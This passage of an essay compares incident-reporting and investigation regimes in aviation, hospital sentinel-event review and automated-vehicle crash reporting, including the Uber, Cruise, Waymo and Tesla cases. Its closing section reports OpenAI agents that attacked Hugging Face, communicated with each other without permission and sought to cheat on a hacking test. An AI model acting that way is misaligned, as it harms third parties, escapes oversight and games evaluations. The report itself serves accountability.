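An accident board learns little about mistakes that do no harm. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning pilots at other airlines.

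The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to fill this gap. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The FAA does not use the reports for enforcement, and it generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. This is close to the reduced fine that Kaplow and Shavell recommended for people who confess, except that the FAA waives the whole fine.

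American aviation's confidential reporting system does not protect reports of accidents or crimes. Pilots can therefore report small mistakes in confidence, while serious harm leads to a public investigation, and they usually know which applies. The system has received more than two million reports, but people choose what to report, and those who fear a penalty have the strongest reason to report.

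Denmark's experience gives a clearer idea of how much people hold back. Danish air traffic controllers used to risk punishment if they reported their own mistakes, and very few reported them. In 2001 parliament made it an offence not to report. It also protected people from punishment for what they reported, with exceptions such as sabotage and accidents, and required the authorities to keep their identities secret. The country's air traffic control service received about 15 reports in the year before the new system and about 980 in its first year.

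Almost all of the increase must have come from people noticing or reporting more, because Danish airspace cannot have become 65 times more dangerous in a year. Some of it may reflect a broader idea of what was worth reporting. The protection and the new penalty for silence began together, so their effects cannot be separated. The incentive models suggest that each would help the other, since a controller who fears punishment for reporting may stay silent despite the penalty, and one who feels safe to report may not bother without it.

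## Sentinel-event review in medicine

An American hospital whose mistake kills a patient has to find out why it happened, but it does not have to report the mistake to the Joint Commission, which accredits it. Danish law, by contrast, requires air traffic controllers to report their mistakes.

### What the Joint Commission expects

The home care edition of the Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Policy* (2026) lists sentinel events for every kind of organisation the Commission accredits. The general threshold is death, permanent harm or severe harm, excluding harm that stems mainly from the patient's illness. Some events count whatever the outcome, such as operating on the wrong patient or giving a radiotherapy dose more than 25 per cent too high, so staff can recognise them without judging how serious the harm was. A hospital that is unsure whether an event qualifies must analyse it anyway.

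The hospital has to tell the patient and family what happened and start investigating immediately. Within 45 business days of learning of the event, it must complete a systematic analysis, usually a root cause analysis, and a plan to prevent a repeat.

Reporting the event to the Commission is optional. A hospital that does report must submit its analysis and plan, without the names of staff or patients, and a specialist at the Commission judges whether they are good enough. If they are not, the hospital gets 15 more business days. Having a sentinel event does not affect a hospital's accreditation, though wilfully failing to respond to one might. The Commission lets only specially trained staff see the documents, later removes identifying details, and publishes only aggregate figures.

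The Commission also sends surveyors to inspect hospitals unannounced, but it tells them not to search for sentinel events or ask about those a hospital has reported. They check only that the hospital has a sound process and finishes its analyses on time. This should make hospitals less afraid of reporting, but it leaves the Commission dependent on what hospitals volunteer. According to the Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Data 2024 Annual Review* (2025), organisations reported all but 15 of the 1,575 sentinel events the Commission received in 2024 themselves. In 2013, 285 of 933 came from other sources.

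Falls made up almost half of the 2024 total, and 332 of the events ended in death. The total was 12 per cent higher than in 2023, but the Commission warns against drawing conclusions about trends from voluntary reports. Reported suicides, for example, rose from 71 to 122 in the year the Commission widened its definition, extending the period after discharge from 72 hours to seven days and adding patients in several outpatient and residential programmes.

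The list will change again in 2027, when the Commission adopts categories from the National Quality Forum, a nonprofit that develops health care standards. Reporting will stay voluntary, according to the trade magazine 24x7.

### Minnesota's public list

Many states require hospitals to report at least some serious events. Minnesota was the first to base a compulsory system on the National Quality Forum's list, and its system now covers 29 kinds of event. *Facility Requirements to Report, Analyze, and Correct*, a Minnesota statute, requires a hospital to report an event to the state within 15 working days of discovering it, and to file the findings of a root cause analysis and an action plan within 60 days of the event. The analysis must consider whether staffing levels contributed.

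The state publishes how many events of each type every hospital reported, but describes causes and remedies only in aggregate, as Minnesota Statutes' *Commissioner Duties and Responsibilities* requires. Readers of the Mankato Free Press could therefore learn that the local Mayo Clinic hospital had reported 15 events in a year, four of which caused serious injury, but not how the hospital explained any of them. Such publication works more like OSHA's press releases than like an accident report, because it pressures the hospital without showing other hospitals what to fix.

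Minnesota also rewards prompt reporting. For most categories of event, a hospital that reports on time avoids a separate state investigation, and licensing boards need not investigate a clinician who told the hospital promptly. If the hospital misses the deadline and the state learns of the event from another source, another office can investigate and publish the results.

The state also looks for events that hospitals have not reported. The Minnesota Department of Health's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that staff check death records every month for signs of unreported events and follow up on press stories. Licensing boards must also tell the department about any events they discover. Death records don't cover patients who survive, so the worst outcomes are probably the most likely to be exposed.

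Data on falls suggest that hospitals report far more events when they are required to. The Minnesota Department of Health's *Adverse Health Events Chartbook* (2026) lists 127 falls that killed or seriously injured a patient over about 15 months. Minnesota, where reporting is mandatory, has less than 2 per cent of the US population, so the same rate nationwide would mean about 6,000 such falls a year. The Joint Commission, which does not require reports, received 776 reports of falls in 2024. The definitions differ, and the Commission does not accredit every hospital, but these differences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

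The annual totals are harder to interpret. Minnesota hospitals reported about 350 events a year before and during the pandemic, but 610 in 2023, according to FOX 9's *MDH says patient safety improving in Minnesota hospitals despite adverse health events*. The total rose to 624 before falling to 589. The health department says that counts can rise because staff speak up more, look harder or have to report more kinds of event. Braunger and Clayton (2014) similarly warned in *Chart*, the *Minnesota Star Tribune*'s searchable list of hospital errors, that a hospital with a high count may simply report borderline cases more diligently. A patient who avoids that hospital could end up at one that reports less and is no safer.

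Hospitals also have a say in how to interpret the threshold. With the health department's support, the Minnesota Hospital Association publishes its own advice on doubtful cases in *Recommendations and Guidance for Application of the Adverse Health Event Definitions* (2026). Shared definitions make the counts easier to compare, though a hospital association has an interest in narrow ones.

### From the event to the action plan

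In Minnesota's latest figures, 40 per cent of the objects left inside patients were packing, such as gauze, that staff had meant to remove later. Suppose a surgeon packs a wound with gauze and asks a nurse to remove it the next morning. The nurse's shift ends with the gauze still in place, and another nurse sends the patient home. Nine days later the patient returns with a fever, and a doctor finds the gauze.

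The hospital reports the event and forms a team that includes people who know the ward. The team interviews the staff, reads the records and sets out what happened in order. It then keeps asking why. The second nurse did not remove the gauze because she did not know about it. She did not know because the surgeon had given the instruction aloud and nobody had written it down. Nobody had written it down because the record system lets a surgeon complete the notes without ordering the removal of gauze packing.

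The Joint Commission recommends that hospitals avoid vague, negative wording when they state a cause, and that they find what lay behind any human error. A failure to act should count as a cause only if the person already had a duty to act. Instead of writing "The nurse failed to check the wound," the team might write that the record system did not require a removal order, which made it more likely that a nurse on a later shift would discharge the patient with the gauze still in place.

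The team then chooses its fixes. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for veterans, ranks fixes by how likely they are to work.

| Strength | Typical fixes | What the hospital could do about the gauze |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Training, warnings, new written policies, double checks | Remind nurses to look for packing |
| Intermediate | Checklists, better software, more staff, fewer distractions | Add packing to the discharge checklist |
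| Stronger | Changes to buildings or equipment, simpler processes, controls that block the error | Make the record system block discharge until someone records the removal |

A reminder works only if a busy nurse remembers it, and a nurse who joins the hospital next month will never have received it. A block in the record system doesn't depend on memory, but it costs more, it could delay a patient if no one recorded that the packing came out, and staff may get used to ticking the box without looking. The hospital therefore has to test even a strong fix like this.

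The Joint Commission asks for at least one fix of intermediate strength or better, so a reminder and a checklist would be enough. The plan must give the job title of the person responsible, a date and a way to measure success. If the hospital has reported the event, it may have to track that measure for at least 120 days. In this case, the hospital could count how many patients with packing had a recorded removal before they went home. That would show whether staff were following the new process, but not whether fewer patients were going home with gauze inside them.

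### Why the fixes are often weak

*Our Current Approach to Root Cause Analysis* (Kellogg et al., 2017) examined 302 analyses from eight years at one academic medical institution. Only 106 proposed any solutions, with 731 proposals among them. The most common were training (20 per cent), process changes (19.6 per cent) and reinforcement of existing policy (15.2 per cent). About a third of the proposals therefore amounted to telling people to do what they should already have been doing, or training them to do it. Several types of event happened again despite repeated analyses. One institution may not be typical, and a process change can be strong or weak depending on the details.

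National figures show a similar tendency. When hospitals reported to the Joint Commission in 2024 that staff had left an object inside a patient, the contributing factor they gave most often was that someone had not followed a policy. The Commission advises hospitals to look for the reasons behind such a violation. If the review team stops at the violation itself, more training is the obvious remedy.

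In *The Problem with Root Cause Analysis*, Peerally and colleagues (2017) give several reasons why the method disappoints. Its name encourages investigators to look for a single cause when an accident usually has several. Hospital teams often lack the time and skills of professional accident investigators, and they work with the colleagues whose conduct they are examining. Hierarchy and internal politics can influence what goes into the report. Each hospital also tends to study its own events one at a time, so it may never learn that another hospital has had the same failure. Some hazards are beyond any one hospital's control. If two drugs come in nearly identical boxes, the best remedy is for the manufacturer to change one, but the hospital can only put up a warning.

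In *How Much of Root Cause Analysis Translates into Improved Patient Safety*, Martin-Delgado and colleagues (2020) reviewed 21 studies of root cause analysis. Only two showed, to some extent, that it had improved safety. Ten identified its recommendations as the main weakness. After more than two decades of use, there is little evidence that the method prevents serious events from recurring, though such events are too rare for this to prove that it fails.

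### How much harm hospitals notice

A sentinel-event rule works only if someone recognises the event. To test how often hospitals do, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) reviewed the medical records of 770 patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, who left hospital in October 2018. A quarter of the patients were harmed by their care. The reviewers found 299 harm events and asked the hospitals what they had recorded about each.

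HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, found that many staff did not regard the missed events as harm or did not usually record such events. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals had missed 49 per cent of the events they answered questions about, and that the inspector general could not tell whether they had missed another 16 per cent. Hospitals were no more likely to record severe harm than temporary harm.

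A patient who dies in hospital was often seriously ill already, and staff may see the death as a known complication. So in medicine, a severity threshold does not ensure that people notice the most severe events.

Hospitals often did not investigate the events they recorded. The inspector general had enough information on 48 of the 94 recorded events. Of those 48, hospitals had investigated 17 and made changes after 11. If the other recorded events followed the same pattern, and hospitals had missed all the unclear ones, about one harm event in 12 led to any change.

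Maxwell (2025), in *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, checked whether hospitals had reported patient harm to the authorities. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of the 94 recorded events, and they reported five. Of the eight events reportable to a state system, they reported one. Two of the unreported events contributed to a patient's death. In one, a patient with dying intestinal tissue had waited five days for surgery. The numbers are small, and the true reporting rate may be somewhat higher because the inspector general counted "don't know" as not reported.

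Maxwell thought confusion about the rules had probably contributed. One hospital did not report an infection because staff believed the patient had arrived with it, although it had developed more than three days after admission. There is little direct evidence of deliberate concealment. But a narrow definition of harm saves a hospital work and embarrassment, so the hospital has less reason to question it, even if nobody intends to hide anything.

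Hospitals have become better at noticing harm since 2012, when the HHS Office of Inspector General (OIG) found that they missed 86 per cent of harm events. Nursing homes also fail to report injuries, even obvious ones. OIG's *Adverse Events*, a list of its audits, includes a September 2025 finding that nursing homes failed to report 43 per cent of falls that put Medicare residents in hospital with major injuries.

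The inspector general recommended that government surveyors prioritize holding hospitals accountable for patient harm. The agency that runs Medicare neither accepted nor rejected the idea, and the inspector general closed the recommendation in November 2025 with no action taken.

### England abandons the threshold

England's National Health Service (NHS) used to have a severity trigger with a duty to report. NHS England's *Serious Incident Framework* (2015) required a hospital to report a serious incident within two working days of identifying it. The hospital then normally had 60 working days to complete an investigation. Serious incidents included avoidable deaths, serious harm and *never events*, a national list of errors that existing safeguards should prevent. In most cases the hospital investigated itself, using root cause analysis, and sent the report to the organisation that paid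 for the care.

NHS England came to believe this produced too many poor investigations. Staff spent time deciding whether an incident met the definition, then rushed to meet the deadline, often without much training in investigation. Hospitals repeatedly investigated the same kinds of incident and reached similar conclusions. Many patients, families and staff also felt excluded from the process.

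In August 2022 NHS England published the *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework* (PSIRF) to replace its *Serious Incident Framework*, and gave hospitals about a year to adopt it. PSIRF abolished the "serious incident" category and the 60-day deadline for investigations. Each hospital now studies its own incidents, complaints and other data, then writes a plan setting out which kinds of incident it will investigate in depth. For others it can use a quicker method, such as a structured discussion among the people involved. Full investigations normally take one to three months, and no more than six.

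Suppose a hospital has 40 serious falls in a year. Under the old framework, it might have written 40 reports recommending alarms and closer supervision. Under PSIRF, it can investigate three thoroughly and spend the time it saves on redesigning bathrooms. This makes sense if the other 37 have familiar causes. But the hospital has to judge that before it investigates them, so it may skip a fall with an unfamiliar cause.

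The 2022 framework kept a few automatic triggers. Hospitals still had to investigate never events and deaths that were more likely than not due to problems in care. The rule about deaths is partly circular, because a hospital may need to investigate a death to know whether problems in care caused it.

NHS England tried an earlier version with early adopters before asking all hospitals to change. Early evaluations mainly examined whether hospitals could put the framework into practice, not whether patients became safer. The results may also be too optimistic, since early adopters were probably more enthusiastic than the average hospital. The number of investigations doesn't show whether patients are safer either, because PSIRF is meant to reduce that number.

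Families and the groups that represent them have objected to how much discretion hospitals now have. The charity Action against Medical Accidents, which supports injured patients and bereaved relatives, feared that hospitals could avoid investigating serious harm. A hospital may reasonably think it has little to learn from its tenth similar death, but that patient's family still wants to know what happened. PSIRF asks hospitals to involve families, and English law requires them to tell patients or relatives about serious safety incidents, but neither lets a family insist on a full investigation.

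England's old framework relied on overstretched hospital staff, and most of its investigations were not independent. Its failure is therefore evidence against making hospitals investigate themselves after every serious event, more than against severity-triggered public review.

### A national investigator with protected evidence

England also has an independent investigator, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which began work in October 2023. It replaced an earlier body that had no comparable legal powers. HSSIB chooses which incidents to investigate, looking for risks that affect patients across the country. It can enter premises, demand documents and require people to answer questions. Its published reports must not assign blame or liability. Like the NTSB, it cannot enforce its recommendations, but the organisations that receive them must reply in writing.

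The Health and Care Act 2022 generally forbids HSSIB to disclose the evidence it collects, including what people say in interviews. HSSIB may make exceptions, for example to deal with a serious and continuing risk to patients. Others who want the evidence can apply to the High Court, which weighs the interests of justice against the damage to future investigations. The protection does not cover the hospital's own records, so families and courts can still seek those from the hospital. HSSIB gives witnesses more protection than the NTSB, which may put witness interviews in a public docket.

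The drawback of protecting this evidence is that a nurse might tell HSSIB something important about a patient's death that the family never hears. Patient groups objected to this while Parliament was considering the law. The government's original bill would have let coroners, who investigate unexplained deaths, see the protected evidence. Parliament removed that exception, partly because inquests are usually public and clinicians might have stopped speaking freely. A coroner now has to apply to the High Court for access.

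In July 2025 Penny Dash's review for the government recommended moving HSSIB's work into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and can prosecute them. The law could still keep the evidence separate, but clinicians would have to trust one part of the organisation not to pass what they said to another.

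## Crash inquiries into automated vehicles

In the United States, companies that run automated vehicles report their crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can also fine them or order a recall. No US law stops the agency from using what a company tells it against that company, whereas English law protects witnesses from having what they tell HSSIB used against them.

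### The duty to report a crash

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current rules, which differ for two kinds of technology. With *Level 2 driver assistance*, such as Tesla's Autopilot, the car steers and controls its speed, but a human driver must keep watching the road. An *automated driving system*, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving, at least in some conditions.

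| What the crash involved | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| A death, hospital treatment, an airbag, or a blow to a pedestrian or cyclist | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | No report | Report within 5 days |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle crashed alone or struck something | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
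| Less damage, and another vehicle struck the automated one | No report | No report |

A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company must still report it if the software handed control back to the driver at the last moment. The deadline runs from when the company hears of the crash, even if the source is a news story or a lawsuit and the company has not checked the facts. A late, incomplete or false report can cost up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million.

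The rules were stricter before June 2025. Companies had one day to report a crash that killed someone, put someone in hospital or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. They also had to report every crash of an automated vehicle, even minor ones. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, although the agency often took several days to follow up. It adds that most companies contact the agency directly after a noteworthy crash anyway.

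In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA, Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the formal report on the last permitted day. Filing on the last day can be a sign of defensive disclosure, but in this case NHTSA already knew about the crash.

In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but complained that the new version dropped some reports and did little about companies that under-report. Under-reporting may be harder to spot now that companies with nothing to report no longer have to confirm this every month. Under the old rule, a company hiding a crash had to file a false statement, but now it can file nothing.

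The $1,000 threshold also gives companies a reason to underestimate damage, as the incentive models predict. But the estimate matters only when another vehicle struck the automated one, because companies must report crashes in which the automated vehicle did the striking, whatever the damage cost.

In May 2026 NHTSA sought approval to keep collecting the crash reports for another three years. It left the rules unchanged after reading 14 public comments. It expects about 3,700 new reports a year on driver assistance and 5,400 on automated driving, and plans to spend about 15 minutes on each of the simplest three-quarters of them. NHTSA therefore uses the reports to screen crashes, and it still decides whether to investigate.

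### How people misread the data

The order does not require companies to report how far their vehicles drive. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) points out that without mileage, researchers cannot calculate a crash rate from the reports. Waymo publishes mileage voluntarily, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) uses it to estimate how far Waymo's cars drove in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026. Dividing the crashes by those estimates gives the rates in the last column.

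| City | Waymo crashes | Estimated miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 million | 7.0 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 million | 7.2 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 million | 2.9 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 million | 10.2 |

Austin had the fewest crashes but the highest estimated crash rate. That rate is probably too high, because the estimate divides recent miles among the cities by their share of all Waymo's driverless miles through the end of 2025. Waymo started in Austin later than in Phoenix or San Francisco, so Austin's share of recent miles was probably larger than its share of the total.

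Comparisons with human drivers can also mislead because drivers often don't call the police about a scraped bumper, while a robotaxi company may have to report one to NHTSA. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) therefore tries to restrict the comparison to crashes serious enough for a police report. It also found that the narratives in companies' crash reports sometimes omit facts that appear elsewhere on the same form.

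Comparing carmakers is also difficult. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes that companies differ in their access to crash information and that several reports can describe the same crash. A carmaker whose cars automatically send it data may look more dangerous than a rival because it reports crashes the rival would never hear about. NHTSA also warns that under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes labelled driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse.

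Companies' own safety statistics can be misleading too. In June 2026 Senator Markey's office (2026) wrote to NHTSA criticising "serious statistical problems" in Tesla's safety data.

### Blacked-out narratives

NHTSA publishes most of each report. A company may ask it to withhold three answers as confidential business information: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. The company must mark the exact words in the narrative that it wants withheld and justify the request.

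Tesla hid the full text of its robotaxi crash narratives for most of a year. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* describes it as the only operator of automated vehicles to do this, while Waymo, Zoox, Avride, May Mobility and others gave detailed accounts. Tesla had argued that rivals could use the information to judge its progress and that publication would harm it financially. It released all 17 narratives in May 2026.

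By Tesla's account, another road user hit a stopped or barely moving Tesla in seven of the crashes. In eight, the Tesla hit something stationary, such as a pole, a chain or a parked truck. The other two involved a reversing car and a dog, which ran off afterwards. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* drew attention to two of the eight, in which a remote human operator had taken over the driving. Tesla's secrecy had hidden evidence in the company's favour as well as some embarrassing failures.

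A competitor would probably gain little from learning that a Tesla reversed into a pole at 1 mph. Tesla has a stronger argument for withholding the technical data behind such reports. In March 2026, it asked NHTSA to keep data on eight reported crashes confidential, on the grounds that the files reveal how its software works, what its cars record and how it investigates incidents (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2026). A rival might well learn something from those files, but outsiders would also need to know how a company investigates its crashes to judge whether it does so properly.

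Tesla continues to redact reports on driver assistance. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two deaths in crashes where a Tesla had stopped in a live traffic lane for reasons that Tesla blacked out. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported three more fatal crashes identified from redacted federal records. NHTSA can read the full reports and can still order a repair, but the redactions keep other carmakers and independent researchers from learning from them.

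### Uber in Tempe

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB chose to investigate and published its findings in November 2019.

The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to expect pedestrians away from crossings. They had also added a one-second pause before emergency manoeuvres, to stop the car from reacting to false alarms, and had disabled Volvo's own automatic braking while their software was driving. A human operator was supposed to intervene, but she was looking at her phone.

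The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, then asked why Uber had relied on her so heavily. A few months before the crash, the company had cut the operators in each car from two to one. Supervisors could have checked recordings to see whether operators were watching the road, but they rarely did. Its self-driving unit had no safety plan and no manager responsible for safety. The board listed these failings as contributing factors and attributed them to an inadequate safety culture.

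Prosecutors did not charge Uber but did charge the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The board's inquiry was more useful for preventing another death, because a company that hires a more attentive operator can still leave that person alone to watch a car for hours with nothing to do.

The board made six recommendations:

- It asked Uber to finish setting up a safety management system, a structured way to find and control risks. Uber had already begun, had put a second operator back in its cars and had left Volvo's braking on. It agreed to sell the unit to another developer, Aurora, in December 2020.
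- It asked NHTSA to make companies submit a safety assessment before testing on public roads, and to evaluate those assessments. NHTSA kept them voluntary.
- It asked Arizona to require an application with a safety plan before any test, and to have experts review it. A state law passed in 2021 instead lets companies certify that they meet certain conditions.
- It asked the association of state vehicle licensing officials to tell its members about the crash and encourage them to require similar applications.

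Uber thus changed more than the governments that were supposed to oversee it. The company had strong reasons to change even without the board's investigation, since it had suspended its tests after the crash and needed permission to resume them in some places.

### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

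More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. Staff planned to show the full video to the mayor's office, NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles, and to rely on it to disclose the dragging. Poor internet connections interrupted the video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The California department said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. It received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October because it considered the cars unsafe and believed Cruise had misrepresented the facts.

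Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what had gone wrong. In its January 2024 report, the firm concluded that the evidence did not establish that anyone had intended to mislead regulators. It attributed the failures to poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. Executives had been preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed the robotaxi for the first collision. Although Cruise was the firm's client, the report was severe enough to suggest that the firm had not simply written what Cruise wanted.

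Cruise's statements to journalists were harder to excuse as a technical mishap. Cruise told them that the robotaxi had braked hard, and kept repeating this after it knew about the dragging. The account was accurate about the first few seconds of the crash but omitted the part that reflected worst on Cruise.

Cruise's written reports to NHTSA, filed under the Standing General Order, had the most serious legal consequences because they omitted the dragging. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. In November it reached a criminal settlement in which it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and paid $500,000. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Cruise kept to the terms. California's utilities regulator had already fined the company $112,500 for withholding information.

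The evidence points to poor judgement in the meetings and concealment in the written reports. The conclusion about concealment is in some tension with Quinn Emanuel's finding about intent. A company may accept a charge to end a case, and the settlement did not establish which individuals, if any, meant to deceive NHTSA.

These penalties total about $2.1 million, which is trivial compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, although high costs and growing competition also influenced the decision. For a company like this, the threat of having its service stopped probably deters concealment much more than a fine does. But if a company expects to lose its permit for the failure itself, the same threat can lead it to hide the failure.

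Cruise fixed the immediate fault by recalling 950 vehicles in November 2023 to change how they behave after a collision. It had been slow to tell officials that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian, but it still learned how to prevent a repeat.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) shows that the agency began investigating Waymo after a news report that one of its cars had failed to stop for one. The car had hit nobody, so the Standing General Order did not require a report. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

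The school district in Austin went on to document 19 such incidents. Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would stop operating during school bus hours, as the district wanted, and whether it planned a recall. Waymo filed a recall on 10 December 2025, by which time it had updated the software in all the affected cars. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a bus, or were about to, and then set off while its lights were still flashing.

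A month later, on 12 January, another Waymo car passed a school bus while the bus's stop arms were out, this time in Austin. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car first stopped correctly, then sent a human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

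The NTSB's preliminary account, released in March 2026, identifies a weakness that changing the driving software alone might not fix, because the software had handed the decision to a person who got it wrong. The NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause. The investigation also shows the value of discretion over which incidents to review, since a rule that opened reviews only after an injury would not have covered this one.

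On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no school bus citation since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car gets a citation only if someone notices and pursues the violation.

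Three weeks later Waymo announced two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. Some had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

### Tesla's open inquiries

NHTSA has several inquiries into Tesla under way, not all of them prompted by crash reports. In September 2026 Tesla began commercial service with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit into how Tesla had decided that the car met federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). NHTSA's *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026) demanded answers under oath by 30 September and warned that falsifying or withholding information could lead to up to 15 years in prison. Tesla answered, but Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab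 Meets Federal Safety Standards*, found that the public version of its reply contained no information.

In October the agency began considering a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the evidence was three videos, and the agency had not yet decided whether to investigate. As with the school buses, members of the public had noticed dangerous driving that no company had to report.

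A larger inquiry concerns about 3.2 million cars with Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver assistance system, and how well it works in glare, fog and dust. It covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, and has reached the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or seeks a recall. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on Electrek's coverage, says the agency demanded the records behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar saves us" in translation. Tesla had stopped fitting radar in some models in 2021. If the document shows that engineers warned about poor visibility, their candour will have helped the regulator and hurt their employer. Lawyers who discourage written reports fear this outcome.

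An outside inquiry can also clear a company's technology. In July 2026 the NTSB found that a Tesla driver in Texas had pressed the accelerator all the way down in a crash into a house that killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that this overrode Autopilot. Fewer people would have believed the same claim from Tesla.

### Looking for crashes that did not happen

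If Uber's changes saved a pedestrian's life, nobody can identify that person. Simulation can provide some of the missing evidence. Volvo ran 20 simulations of the Tempe crash with its automatic braking switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, but the result is good evidence that leaving the braking on would prevent some similar crashes. The simulations cannot show how often such crashes would otherwise have happened.

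It is easier to show that a fix has failed than that it has worked. Austin's school buses carry cameras that photograph passing vehicles, so the district had a record that Waymo did not control. Without it, Waymo's statement that it had updated every car might have ended the matter. The cameras could eventually provide evidence of success if they record far fewer violations per mile once Waymo has changed both its software and how its remote assistants work.

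The two best-documented cases provide little evidence about whether a company's improvements last, because neither company still runs its own robotaxi programme. Their competitors could read the findings, but no public record shows which of them changed a design as a result. Cruise's concealment was also unusual because it failed within days. The crash happened on a city street, with witnesses and a video. A fault that a company hides will probably never be studied if it injures no one and no outsider records it.

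### Britain's inspectors

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates investigation from punishment more clearly than American law does. It requires the government to appoint inspectors to investigate incidents involving automated vehicles. Their job is to reduce future risk, not to establish blame or liability. They can enter premises, examine vehicles and demand information. They choose which incidents to investigate, rather than having to investigate every incident above a severity threshold.

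Licensing and penalties are a separate part of the system. The Act makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false information, with heavier penalties if this causes death or serious injury. Senior managers can be personally liable. A British company that left out a fact as important as the dragging in San Francisco could therefore be prosecuted, while its engineers could still explain the failure to inspectors who were not building a case against them.

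None of this has been tested in practice. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, but planned to allow pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026. Until the inspectors start work, a serious crash in one of those pilots would be mainly a matter for the police, who have to consider whether anyone committed an offence.

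## Reviews of AI failures in 2026

Britain's inspectors will deal only with vehicles. In the United States, no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate harm caused by other kinds of AI agent. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, made this point in an article quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. Outside reviews of such failures in 2026 therefore depended largely on the consent of the companies involved.

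### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had communicated with one another without permission and were mostly looking for ways to cheat on a hacking test. On 29 July, eight days after publicly taking responsibility, OpenAI agreed terms with METR for an outside investigation. The three investigators from METR and Redwood Research started work at OpenAI's offices that evening.

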